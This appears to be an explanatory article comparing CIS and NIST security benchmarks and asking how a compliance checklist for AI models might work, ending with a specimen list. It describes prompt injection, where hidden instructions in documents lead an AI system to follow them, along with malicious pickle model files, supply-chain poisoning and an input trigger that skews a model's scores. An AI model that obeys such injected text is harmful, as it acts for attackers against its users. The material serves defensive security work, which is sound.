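# Compliance checklists for AI models based on NIST and CIS security benchmarks

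## What is a security benchmark, and how is compliance checked?

A security benchmark is a published list of secure settings for one computing product, such as an operating system or a database, with a test and a fix for each setting. An administrator checks the product against the list, by hand or with a program, and records which settings match. The best-known lists come from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that released its first benchmark in 2000 and now publishes more than 100. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a public repository of similar lists from many publishers. NIST's guide to the repository, *National Checklist Program for IT Products* (Quinn and Heiserman, 2026), includes AI systems among the things such a list may cover. Whether anyone could write a useful list for an AI model, and what a pass would be worth, depends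 a good deal on how the existing lists work.

Products need these lists because vendors may leave restrictive settings switched off so that a product works for every customer on the first day. The buyer then has to harden the product, which means removing or restricting the features an attacker could use. Quinn and Heiserman give four uses for a checklist: configuring a product, verifying the configuration, spotting unauthorised changes, and producing evidence of the product's security state. Compliance here means meeting the written requirements, which is different from being secure. According to the NIST guide, no checklist can make a system completely secure, and the system's owner still has to install patches.

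### Four things called "standards"

A company that claims to "meet the standard" in computer security could be talking about any of four quite different documents.

Settings lists are the most concrete. They include the CIS Benchmarks and the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), which the Defense Information Systems Agency writes for the US Defense Department. The two differ mainly in strictness. The STIGs can be stricter because military publishers know fairly precisely what hardware and software their users run. Quinn and Heiserman describe the military settings as a high-water mark for civilian agencies and advise testing each one before using it widely.

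A control catalogue is more general than a settings list. A control is a safeguard that an organisation or system must have, such as access logging, and a catalogue is a list of controls from which an organisation selects. NIST's SP 800-53 is one catalogue, and the CIS Controls, which are separate from the CIS Benchmarks, are another. A catalogue requires secure configuration settings, while the settings list gives the specific files and values. Many settings lists also include cross-references to the catalogue. For example, *5.2.10 Ensure SSH root login is disabled*, a copy of a CIS item published by the scanner vendor Tenable, refers to CM-6, the SP 800-53 control on configuration settings.

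ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard for how an organisation runs its security. It requires managers to assess risks, choose controls to match, assign responsibility for those controls and correct what goes wrong. An outside certification body audits this work and issues a certificate for a stated part of the organisation, but the certificate gives a customer little information about any one server.

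Finally, product certification applies to products that vendors sell. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product against a written statement of its security properties. FIPS 140 provides for a similar evaluation of cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt and decrypt data. A certificate covers particular versions in particular configurations and doesn't ensure that the buyer installs the product correctly.

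The four kinds often refer to one another. For example, government checklists may call for FIPS 140 encryption, and CIS notes that the payment-card industry's standard refers to CIS benchmarks. But one kind does not substitute for another. A hospital could hold an ISO certificate and run a FIPS-validated encryption module on a server that fails half the items in its CIS benchmark.

### One item, taken apart

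Administrators usually manage a Linux server remotely through a program called SSH. The "root" account can change anything on the server. One long-standing CIS item forbids logging in as root over SSH, and its parts are typical of CIS items.

The title names the desired state: "Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled", where `sshd` is the server side of SSH and `PermitRootLogin` the setting. A number precedes it, but the number is a poor guide, since the same requirement appears as 5.2.8, 5.2.10, 5.1.22 or 5.2.20 depending on the product and edition. (Hence the NIST guide's advice that developers give each setting a globally unique identifier.)

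The profile comes next, and for this item it is Level 1. CIS describes Level 1 as a base recommendation that an organisation can apply fairly quickly without hindering its business. Level 2 is for environments where security is the top priority, and its settings can cause harm if applied carelessly. Many benchmarks also have a STIG profile, which gathers the recommendations specific to the Defense Department's guides.

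The description and rationale explain what the setting does and why it matters. In the version that Tenable's *5.2.20 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled* reproduces, the default is `prohibit-password`, which lets root log in with a cryptographic key but not with a password. The item requires disabling root login over SSH entirely. Administrators must then log in under their own names before taking on root's powers, so the logs record who did what. The published rationale wrongly describes this as limiting "opportunity for non-repudiation". Individual accounts limit repudiation, because they make it harder to deny an action. The error appears in several editions.

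A benchmark's audit procedure is the test for compliance. O'Reilly's *Ensuring SSH root login is disabled* quotes one from an older benchmark for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, in which the auditor runs `grep "^PermitRootLogin" /etc/ssh/sshd_config` and checks that the output is `PermitRootLogin no`. The command prints the line whatever its value, so a person has to read the output and decide whether the setting complies.

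The remediation is to edit the same file so that the line reads `PermitRootLogin no`. Tenable's *5.1.22 Ensure sshd PermitRootLogin is disabled* notes that the first occurrence of an option takes precedence, so an earlier line, or an earlier file that the main one pulls in, can override the setting. According to a Red Hat support page, CIS hardening on versions 9 and 10 of its system writes the setting into a separate file, and administrators who then put `yes` in the main file still cannot log in as root. The old audit command would report a failure on such a machine, although the machine refuses root logins as the item requires. The command could also pass a machine whose main file contains `no` while a `yes` from somewhere else takes effect, so the test can be wrong in either direction even for a single on-off setting.

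That support page also shows that a correct setting can lock administrators out of a machine, which is why CIS recommends trying its guidance in a test environment first.

### How CIS reaches consensus

Volunteers write most of this text. Subject-matter experts and CIS staff set the scope of a benchmark, then draft and test the items. CIS announces the draft and invites anyone to discuss it in tickets and threads on its development website. The CIS lead and the experts review the comments and revise the draft. CIS then makes a last call for participation, which opens a final review that it says lasts two weeks on average. CIS publishes the benchmark once the remaining comments are answered and the community agrees. Anyone who disagrees with a published setting can open a ticket, and accepted changes go into the next release.

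Vendors may take part, which is sensible because they know the settings best, but they also have a commercial interest in how demanding the list is. The process gets experts to agree that a setting is wise and workable, but no step requires evidence that the setting has stopped attacks. CIS has mapped items to known attack techniques, and Jarose reports in *Cyber-Attack Defense* that 83% of the CIS items for Windows 10 match at least one. A match means only that the item could disrupt that technique. The mapping doesn't show whether organisations that follow such lists suffer fewer incidents.

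### From a written item to a scan

Checking one line on one server takes a minute. Checking 200 settings on several thousand servers takes software, and the software needs the list in a form it can process. NIST's format for this is the Security Content Automation Protocol, or SCAP. Prisaca, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)*, define version 1.4 as a bundle of 12 specifications, of which three do most of the work here:

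- XCCDF is the language of the checklist itself: the items, their grouping into profiles, and the results.
- OVAL is the language of the tests. An OVAL definition describes a state of the machine, such as a certain value in a certain file, in terms a scanner can evaluate.
- OCIL covers checks that no scanner can perform by inspecting the machine, and collects answers from people or from existing records.

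The remaining specifications supply standard names for products, settings and known flaws, scores for severity, report formats and digital signatures.

A scan of the root-login item works roughly as follows. The scanner loads the bundle and compares the machine with the product named in it. CIS says its own scanner returns "Not Applicable" if they don't match. Items outside the profile the operator chose come back as "Not Selected". For each remaining item, the scanner finds the XCCDF rule. The rule points to an OVAL definition elsewhere in the bundle, which contains the test, so several checklists can share one test. The scanner follows the pointer, reads the setting from the machine, compares it with the required value and writes the outcome to a results file. The rule can also include a fix. ATO Pathways' *Disable SSH Root Login* gives the requirement in this form, with an identifier,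 a severity of "medium" and a script that makes the change.

NIST has a tool that checks whether SCAP content follows the format, but not whether the test examines the right thing. The same check can also give different results on local and remote scans. CIS warns in its release notes that this may happen with one item in its Debian 12 and Ubuntu 24 benchmarks, and that the local result is the accurate one.

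### What a score counts

CIS's scanner, CIS-CAT Pro, turns the results into a percentage. CIS (2021) gives the formula:

score = (items passed ÷ items that could pass or fail) × 100

CIS's *HTML Report* explains that an item may involve several tests and passes only if all of them pass. Every item counts equally toward the score. A server that passes 190 of a benchmark's 200 items therefore scores 95%, even if one of the ten failures is the root-login item and the server accepts root's password from anywhere on the internet.

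| What the owner does | Items counted as passed | Score | Root login open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 190 of 200 | 95.0% | Yes |
| Fixes only the root-login item | 191 of 200 | 95.5% | No |
| Fixes the other nine | 199 of 200 | 99.5% | Yes |
| Records exceptions for all ten | 200 of 200 | 100% | Yes |

The most valuable repair on the list raises the score by half a point. The last row is possible because CIS's reporting dashboard allows exceptions. According to CIS, an organisation that judges it has already dealt with a risk by other means can use an exception to turn a "Fail" into a "Pass". This is often legitimate, since an extra firewall, for example, may well keep outsiders away from SSH altogether. But a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether an exception was justified or merely convenient.

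CIS marks an item "Manual" when its check can't be fully automated, and leaves it out of the overall score. A server can therefore score 100% even if nobody has checked its manual items. CIS says these items are as important as the automated ones, and it replaced the older labels, "Scored" and "Not Scored", to lessen confusion.

Giving severe items more weight helps a little. OpenSCAP, another scanner, does this by default, using a weighted average. Preisler (2017), in *OpenSCAP Evaluation Report summary*, explained this to a user who had scanned a Red Hat server against a STIG and complained that the numbers in the report did not add up. The scan had 112 passes and 103 failures, which would give about 52% in a flat count. If the root-login item in the earlier example had ten times the weight of any other, that server's score would drop from 95% to about 91%, which still looks good. An average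 of 200 items cannot single out the one that matters, which is presumably why Quinn and Heiserman want monitoring to show risk in the context of the whole system instead of a flat list of passes and failures.

### Who decides that an item passes

The assessor is the person, firm or tool that decides whether a requirement is met. The word "compliant" can refer to a decision by any of three very different kinds of assessor.

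In a self-declaration, the organisation assesses its own compliance. CIS's *CSAT Pro User Guide* describes a web application for this, in which staff record how far they have implemented each safeguard in the CIS Controls. The exercise is cheap and useful for planning, but its accuracy depends on how candid and well informed the staff are.

With an automated scan, software reads the settings instead of a person. The scan is repeatable and can run daily, which matters because configurations drift. The operator still chooses which machines to scan, which profile to apply and which exceptions to allow, and the scanner can check only information available from the machine itself. Machine-readable results are also not always checked by a machine, since an OCIL questionnaire produces structured results from answers that a person typed in.

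In an independent audit, an outsider examines records, interviews staff and inspects a sample of systems. An auditor can ask about things that configuration files don't show, such as whether anyone reads the access logs. But audits are slow and infrequent, and their value depends on the auditor's competence and independence.

A claim of compliance with a CIS Benchmark means little unless it specifies the edition, the profile, the machines in scope, any exceptions, and who or what did the checking.

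### A recent set of scores

In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (August 2026), Konala, Kumar and colleagues used the CIS-CAT Pro scanner to test whether AI models could write server set-up code that meets CIS Benchmarks. Ansible configures servers from written instructions, and a "role" is a reusable package of those instructions. The team gathered 278 roles for installing either Tomcat, which runs Java web applications, or MongoDB, a database. People had written 246 of them and shared them in a public repository. The other 32 came from 16 AI models, which each wrote one role for Tomcat and one for MongoDB. The researchers deployed roles in isolated test environments and scanned the results against Level 1 items, 21 for Tomcat and 7 for MongoDB.

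| Who wrote the role | Tomcat | MongoDB |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |
| Best human-written role | 23.8% | 42.85% |

The other 12 models did not produce working code that satisfied the constraints. All 16 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

The gap between the top and bottom rows is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers put the CIS requirements, including the exact values, into the models' prompts and then scored the output against them. The human authors had written general-purpose roles for a public repository, and nothing indicates that they were aiming for a CIS score. Most had not included the configuration files where the settings would go. The study therefore measures how well a model follows a list of requirements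 it has been given. When the researchers asked the same models for a Tomcat role with no security guidance, all 16 produced code with security weaknesses, and none used Ansible's encrypted store for passwords. The researchers scored that first round with a code-quality measure instead of the CIS scanner, so its results can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

The top score has the same problem as the worked example, on a smaller scale. With 21 items, 95.2% means 20 passes and one failure, but the percentage does not show which item failed. The prompt's requirements included restricting access to the log directory and disabling the port through which Tomcat accepts a shutdown command, and missing either one would lower the score by the same 4.8 points. Pixtral Large's 47.1% does not match any whole number of items out of 21. It could be eight out of 17, if four items returned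 neither a pass nor a fail and were left out of the calculation, but it could equally be a mistake.

Konala and colleagues mistakenly write that CIS Benchmarks sort their requirements into three "Implementation Groups". Those groups belong to the CIS Controls, the catalogue, while the benchmarks have Levels.

### The other meaning of "benchmark"

The same paper also uses "benchmark" in the usual AI sense of a fixed set of questions or tasks for measuring what a model can do, without noting the difference. Under "benchmark performance" it lists results for 11 of the 16 models on SWE-bench, a collection of software-engineering tasks. One of the study's findings involves both senses of the word. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest SWE-bench score of the group, 80.2%, but failed to produce a usable role because its code was incomplete and contained syntax errors.

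Each item in a CIS Benchmark is a requirement in its own right. A failure can be traced to a particular line in a particular file, and correcting that line removes the risk the item describes from that machine. The tasks in SWE-bench, by contrast, are a sample used to measure a general ability. Teaching the model the answer to one failed task would make that task unreliable as evidence and would do little to improve the ability.

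From here on, "security benchmark" means only a published list of secure settings with a test and a fix for each. A fixed set of prompts or tasks for measuring an AI model is a "test suite", even if its makers call it a benchmark.

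## Which security frameworks have been extended to AI?

NIST and CIS have both begun to extend their security control catalogues to AI, but neither has yet written a settings list for AI models. Other bodies have published their own AI frameworks, one of which can lead to a certificate. NIST's work on SP 800-53 is a good place to begin because many organisations already know that catalogue and NIST has published sample text for individual controls.

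### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay is a selection of controls from a catalogue, adapted for one kind of system. Whoever writes it can add or leave out controls, reword them and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. In an August concept paper, NIST (2025) proposed a series of overlays for AI called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST presents them as a starting point and doesn't require anyone to use them.

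The plan covers five use cases, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes:

- Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The main example is an assistant built on a large language model.
- Predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies from past data, as in credit decisions or résumé screening.
- A single AI agent, which plans and takes actions with limited human supervision.
- Several agents working together.
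- AI development, where the controls protect the models and other products of a developer's work.

Predictive AI is the only use case with any draft overlay text. NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline for it in January that covers two scenarios, predicting equipment failures from sensor data and screening job candidates. Companies running chatbots or agents have a description of their use case but no overlay to apply.

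The schedule has slipped. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and said it would finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing later than the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026.

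COSAiS became COSIS because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The five use cases are the same apart from the wording, and older documents keep their titles. NIST's AI testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre has also worked on voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation, which are separate from the overlays.

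NIST builds an overlay by matching attacks from its own taxonomy of attacks on AI to controls in SP 800-53. It assumes that the organisation already has the "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious harm. It then tailors the selected controls to the use case. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption about the baseline. The assumption matters because an organisation without those controls would get AI-specific advice that relies on safeguards it doesn't have.

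### One control, before and after

Control RA-05 deals with scanning for vulnerabilities. It has a blank for the frequency of scans, which each organisation normally fills in for itself. The January outline proposes an AI version:

| Part of RA-05 | General control | Draft for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Monitor and scan the system for vulnerabilities | Unchanged |
| When to scan | At a frequency, or by a random process, that the organisation sets | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets |
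| Explanation | Written for IT systems in general | Adds machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries, changing computing resources and model files |

An assessor could easily check the first of the new scanning times by looking for a scan from the date of deployment. It is harder to judge what counts as "significant". In NIST's recruitment scenario, the organisation updates its model after interviews and hires, and it is unclear from the draft whether each update calls for a new scan. The last part of the new text replaces one blank with another.

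The draft also has no test for weaknesses in the model itself. An ordinary vulnerability scanner would report an outdated machine-learning library, but it wouldn't detect that a certain phrase in a résumé always raises the candidate's score.

RA-05 is the most heavily adapted of the 11 controls for which NIST gives sample text, and the only one with a new value in a blank. None of the 11 has a new requirement. In the other ten, NIST adds only to the "discussion", the explanatory text that accompanies a control. For example, the discussion of AC-06, on giving users the least access they need, now extends to AI agents and automated services. Organisations need only "consider" its suggestion of separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the agents that monitor it.

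SA-15(01), on quality metrics, comes closer to a pass condition. NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that misses its quality metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks. But the organisation chooses both the metrics and the levels a model must meet, so two companies could apply the same control and accept very different models.

The outline's template has fields for a control's life-cycle phase, assumptions, tailoring and related attacks, but not for how to test it. NIST publishes the assessment procedures for SP 800-53 separately, in SP 800-53A, and could add AI versions there. The lack of recommended settings for AI models is a bigger gap. The 48 further controls the outline proposes include CM-06, which covers configuration settings. An organisation applying CM-06 to a Linux server can take the settings from a CIS Benchmark, but it would have to work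 out its own for a model.

This light editing is deliberate. In slides for an online event, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), NIST said that controls for AI would "largely be similar" to those for any software. That is reasonable for stolen passwords and unpatched servers, which are the same problem whether or not the server runs a model. It is less convincing for attacks that work through a model's ordinary inputs, which can succeed even when the software is fully patched.

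### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 outcomes for a security programme to achieve without prescribing how. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes how urgent each outcome is in three areas. Only the first, "Secure", is about protecting an organisation's AI systems. "Defend" is about using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" is about resisting attackers who use AI.

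Priority 1 is "high", for outcomes that an organisation should typically address first. Priority 2 is "moderate" and comes next. Priority 3 is "foundational", which means less urgent but still important. The same outcome can have a different priority in each area, as in these examples from the draft:

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's mission informs its risk management | 3 | 3 | 3 |
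| The organisation considers what stakeholders need and expect | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| The organisation understands its legal and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The organisation knows which services it depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The organisation sets and maintains its tolerance for risk | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" that draws on field observations and expert opinion. The draft doesn't always give a reason for a priority of 1 or 2, although they say it does. The "2" for stakeholders under Thwart has no explanation except that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

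Some of the draft's advice would be very hard to assess. Under the draft, users in an organisation that depends on AI need to understand how the AI makes decisions and how to spot its mistakes. Researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular answer, so an assessor would have to decide how much understanding is enough. Other parts are more practical. A law firm's summary on Mondaq highlights inventories of models, agents, access keys and datasets, checks on where training data came from, and a named human owner for an AI system's actions. An assessor could ask to see any of these, but they would only show whether the organisation knows what AI it runs, not how well that AI withstands attack.

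The Profile is still a draft. Public comment closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST (2026) presented proposed changes at a working session on 28 April. Two more sessions followed in May, according to NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST planned to release the next version, the "initial public draft", during 2026.

### What CIS has published

CIS has finished more of its AI guidance than NIST has. In April 2026 CIS (2026) released three companion guides, written with two security vendors, Astrix Security and Cequence Security:

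- The language-model guide covers risks from prompts, from the handling of context, and from the exposure of sensitive information.
- The agent guide covers the safe use of tools, limits on autonomy, and access to company systems.
- The third guide covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. It concentrates on access to those tools, on audit records, and on "non-human identities" such as the keys and service accounts that software uses to log in.

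All three apply the CIS Controls catalogue to AI, so they are advice to an organisation about its safeguards rather than CIS Benchmarks. The choice of co-authors may have influenced the emphasis, since Astrix specialises in non-human identities and Cequence in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Both areas are real weak points in agent systems, but these vendors also sell products for them.

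In July, CIS (2026) followed the guides with a spreadsheet workbook in which staff map safeguards to their AI systems, assign owners and track progress. It covers identifying and governing the organisation's AI, securing its software and suppliers, and protecting data. Like CIS's earlier self-assessment application, it records what the organisation says it has done.

The nearest thing to a CIS Benchmark for AI is a pair of "hardened images" that CIS (2026) launched in April on Amazon's cloud marketplace. A hardened image is a copy of an operating system with the CIS Benchmark settings already applied. These two use Amazon Linux 2023 and Ubuntu 24.04. One is for running AI on graphics processors, and the other is for large-scale computing such as simulations.

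These images help protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who takes over the host machine may be able to copy the weights and run the model elsewhere. But the settings don't affect how the model responds to its input. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the AI system follows them. A host could score 100% on its CIS Benchmark even if its model followed such instructions every time.

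None of these products is a CIS Benchmark for an AI model, and neither CIS's announcements nor NIST's overlay outline mentions a STIG for one. There is probably no published list of security settings for a model itself yet.

### Four other frameworks

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, has written a separate control catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) set out what an auditor should inspect at a company that develops models.

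Under control AIS-09, a provider must validate, filter or block adversarial inputs in line with its own policies and the law. The auditor checks that the provider has a documented process and working technical mechanisms. The provider must also hold regular red-teaming exercises, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses, and act on the findings. The guidelines call for metrics on how well the defences work but set no minimum, so a provider whose filter stops 60% of attacks and one whose filter stops 99% could both pass.

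AIS-04, on secure development, is more specific. The auditor takes a sample of models and confirms that each one went through adversarial testing, privacy evaluation and bias assessment before release. The auditor also verifies that the weights carry a digital signature, which lets software detect any later change to the file. A program can run this check and get a definite answer, much as it can with the root-login item in a CIS Benchmark. However, a valid signature doesn't show that the model was safe when the provider signed it.

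ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001, and an organisation can be certified under it for how it governs AI. The Alliance's guidelines direct auditors to any such certificates as evidence of independent assessment, so an audit under one framework may rely partly on an audit under another.

Two further standards deal with AI systems more directly. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to disposal. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of weaknesses in web applications, has an AI verification standard made up of individual requirements for a tester to check.

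| Framework | Object checked | Type of evidence | Certifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix, for model providers | The provider's policies, development process and safeguards | Policies, interviews, sampled records, red-team findings | The guidelines support an audit but do not themselves provide a certificate |
| EN 304 223 | AI models and systems, and the organisations responsible for them | Design records, documentation of data and models, security tests | ETSI writes the standard but issues no certificates |
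| OWASP's AI verification standard | An AI application, including its model, data and surrounding software | Tests, with review of code and configuration | OWASP issues no certificates |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Policies, risk assessments, records, interviews | Yes, by an outside certification body |

ISO/IEC 42001 offers the clearest route to a certificate of any of these frameworks, but it deals least directly with the model itself. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) call certification to the standard the strongest sign of due diligence now available, but say that it covers organisational governance and does not supply the technical evidence that EU law demands. Cilla Ugarte is a certified lead auditor for the standard and founded the company that develops software for producing the missing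 evidence, an interest that the paper declares.

### OSCAL and the AI Act

That software uses OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which is NIST's machine-readable format for controls and evidence. SCAP, the format behind automated scans, contains tests that a scanner runs on a machine. OSCAL handles the records around such tests. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe six kinds of OSCAL document:

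- a catalogue of controls
- a profile, which selects controls for a particular setting, much as an overlay does
- a component definition, which describes how a tool or system implements certain controls
- an assessment plan, with what to test, when and against which criteria
- assessment results, with values and times
- a plan of action for whatever failed

NIST also defines a system security plan, which the paper omits. When everything is in a common format, an auditor's software can trace a failed test to the control it checks without anyone copying figures between reports. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government, requires OSCAL, according to the paper.

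The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues found no OSCAL catalogue for them, so they wrote 16 additional properties for the format. Three of the properties define a test by its metric, comparison and threshold. Others give the stage at which to run the test, whether failure should stop the process or only raise a warning, and the risk the test addresses. One property records the justification for the threshold, which is useful because an auditor can't tell from the number alone who chose it or why.

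The team tried this on a credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 records from a public German dataset. Their software read the requirements, ran five checks and wrote the results in OSCAL:

| Check | Required | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the two outcomes in the data | Above 0.20 | 0.429 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by gender in the data | Above 0.80 | 0.818 | Pass |
| Disparate impact by age in the data | Above 0.50 | 0.286 | Fail |
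| Accuracy of the model | At least 0.70 | 0.795 | Pass |
| Gender gap in the model's positive predictions | Below 0.10 | 0.012 | Pass |

Disparate impact is the rate of favourable outcomes in one group divided by the rate in another. The 0.80 threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines. The software recorded the failure on age as an open risk and added it to the plan of action.

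The pass on gender is doubtful. The paper also reports "positive rates" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which give a ratio of 27.68 ÷ 35.16, or 0.787, below the threshold. Those rates are probably the shares of people with bad credit, because bad risks make up 30% of the dataset. If good credit is the favourable outcome, the ratio is 64.84 ÷ 72.32, or 0.897, which passes comfortably. Including the reported figure, there are three possible results for this check, and one fails. The team validated its OSCAL files against NIST's schema, but that can't detect a metric calculated on the wrong outcome.

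A second trial used a model that outlines body parts in medical scans. It produced 37 rows of results, but the paper doesn't report the scores, so the trial shows only that the software can run on a different kind of model. The planned checks in both trials measured data balance, fairness or accuracy. None tested resistance to attack, although cybersecurity is one of the duties the format is supposed to cover.

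The paper gives August 2026 as the date the high-risk duties take effect, but the EU has since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay leaves some time to extend the method to language models, which Cilla Ugarte and colleagues list as future work. OSCAL could record the result of a prompt-injection test as easily as a fairness ratio, but somebody would first have to choose the attacks and decide how many can succeed before the model fails the test.

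## What could a checklist for an AI model specify?

The root-login item in a CIS Benchmark works because a single setting controls whether SSH lets root log in. If the setting in effect is `no`, SSH rejects every root login. A language model has very few settings of this kind. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can identify a single weight that determines whether the model will help a user plan a poisoning.

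An operator controls some settings around the model, including temperature and the system prompt. Temperature governs how random the wording of a reply is. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An auditor can confirm that it includes "never reveal customer records", but the model may still reveal one because the prompt is only text for it to interpret.

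CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* lists other things that can change a model's behaviour, including the documents it retrieves, further training, and unannounced updates by the provider. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, adds that the randomness of generative AI strains long-standing methods of software testing. Testers normally expect the same input to give the same output.

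A useful checklist for an AI model would have to cover more than settings. Its items could fall into five groups, based on what the assessor inspects: the model file, the protection of the weights, the settings of the product that uses the model, the model's measured behaviour, and the developer's procedures.

### A specimen list

The following list is an illustration, and no standards body has adopted it.

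| No. | Requirement | What the assessor inspects | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's files carry a valid signature from the named developer | Model file | Yes/no |
| 2 | Every weights file is in a format that cannot run code | Model file | Yes/no |
| 3 | A signed record names the training data, the training process and any earlier model used | Model file | Yes/no |
| 4 | Only people on an approved list can reach the weights, and a log records each access | Protection of weights | Yes/no |
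| 5 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights | Protection of weights | Yes/no |
| 6 | The agent can reach only approved network addresses | Deployment settings | Yes/no |
| 7 | The agent can use only approved tools | Deployment settings | Yes/no |
| 8 | A log that the agent cannot alter records every tool it uses | Deployment settings | Yes/no |
| 9 | A person approves each irreversible action before it happens | Deployment settings | Yes/no |
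| 10 | The model complies with no more than 1% of harmful requests | Measured behaviour | Statistical estimate |
| 11 | The agent obeys hidden instructions in no more than 1% of prompt-injection tests | Measured behaviour | Statistical estimate |
| 12 | Outside testers examined this version before release, and the developer recorded its response to each finding | Developer procedures | Yes/no |

Some of the yes/no items first require a judgement, such as which actions count as irreversible. The two estimates are the only items about what the model itself does. If every item counted equally, a system that failed only those two would score 83%.

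Much of a checklist could come from existing requirements. Version 1.0 of OWASP's AI verification standard has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements, such as "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Each requirement has a level from 1 (essential safeguards) to 3 (defences against sophisticated attackers). HITRUST certifies AI systems against up to 44 AI-specific requirements, including several on access, logging and the origin of models.

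### The model file

A developer usually releases a model as a folder of files, and the file format matters because loading some formats runs code. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and a malicious file can use them to run an attacker's program on the computer that loads it. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weight values. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes it as secure, noting that it has been independently audited.

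In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues found them in 9.3%, or 929 of 10,023 repositories. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different samples and methods. Kellas and colleagues counted repositories of any age and identified pickle by file extension. Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and they checked doubtful files to see whether loading them involved pickle. Developers of new models probably use safer formats more often, but many people still download the older models.

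A checklist could instead allow pickle files that pass a malware scan, but scanners can raise many false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in the study by Qin and colleagues. All 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" were harmless. The team's own scanner had a false-alarm rate of only 0.7% and caught all 92 malicious files, though the team tested it on its own collection. Requiring a safe format avoids having to decide which scanner to trust. The requirement has to cover every weights file in the folder because, as Kellas and colleagues point out, developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle version beside it.

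A signature shows who made a file, which a safe format doesn't. The developer's software computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The buyer's software checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hashes again from the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest.

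Before any of this, the buyer has to decide whose signature to trust, according to CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI. A valid signature from a stranger shows only that the stranger signed the files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common signature format and a command for checking it. Written out in the form of a CIS item, the requirement might look like this:

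| Part | Specimen item 1 |
|---|---|
| Title | Ensure the model's files carry a valid signature from the named developer |
| Profile | Level 1 |
| Description | The developer signs a manifest of every file in the release, including weights, configuration files and templates. |
| Rationale | If anyone changes a signed file after release, its hash no longer matches the manifest. |
| Audit | Run `model_signing verify FOLDER --signature FILE --identity DEVELOPER --identity_provider PROVIDER`. Then compare the manifest with the files that the system loads. The item passes if the command succeeds and the manifest includes all of those files. |
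| Remediation | Stop using the model. Download the release again from the developer and repeat the audit. If it still fails, contact the developer. |
| Answer | Yes/no |

The comparison with the loaded files is included because signing only the weights leaves templates and configuration files open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) makes this point and adds that developers rarely sign the whole bundle on open model sites. Signing is practical for at least one large publisher, since NVIDIA says it signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue.

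The time of signing matters too, because an insider could alter a model after training but before publication. A signature added at publication would then cover the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

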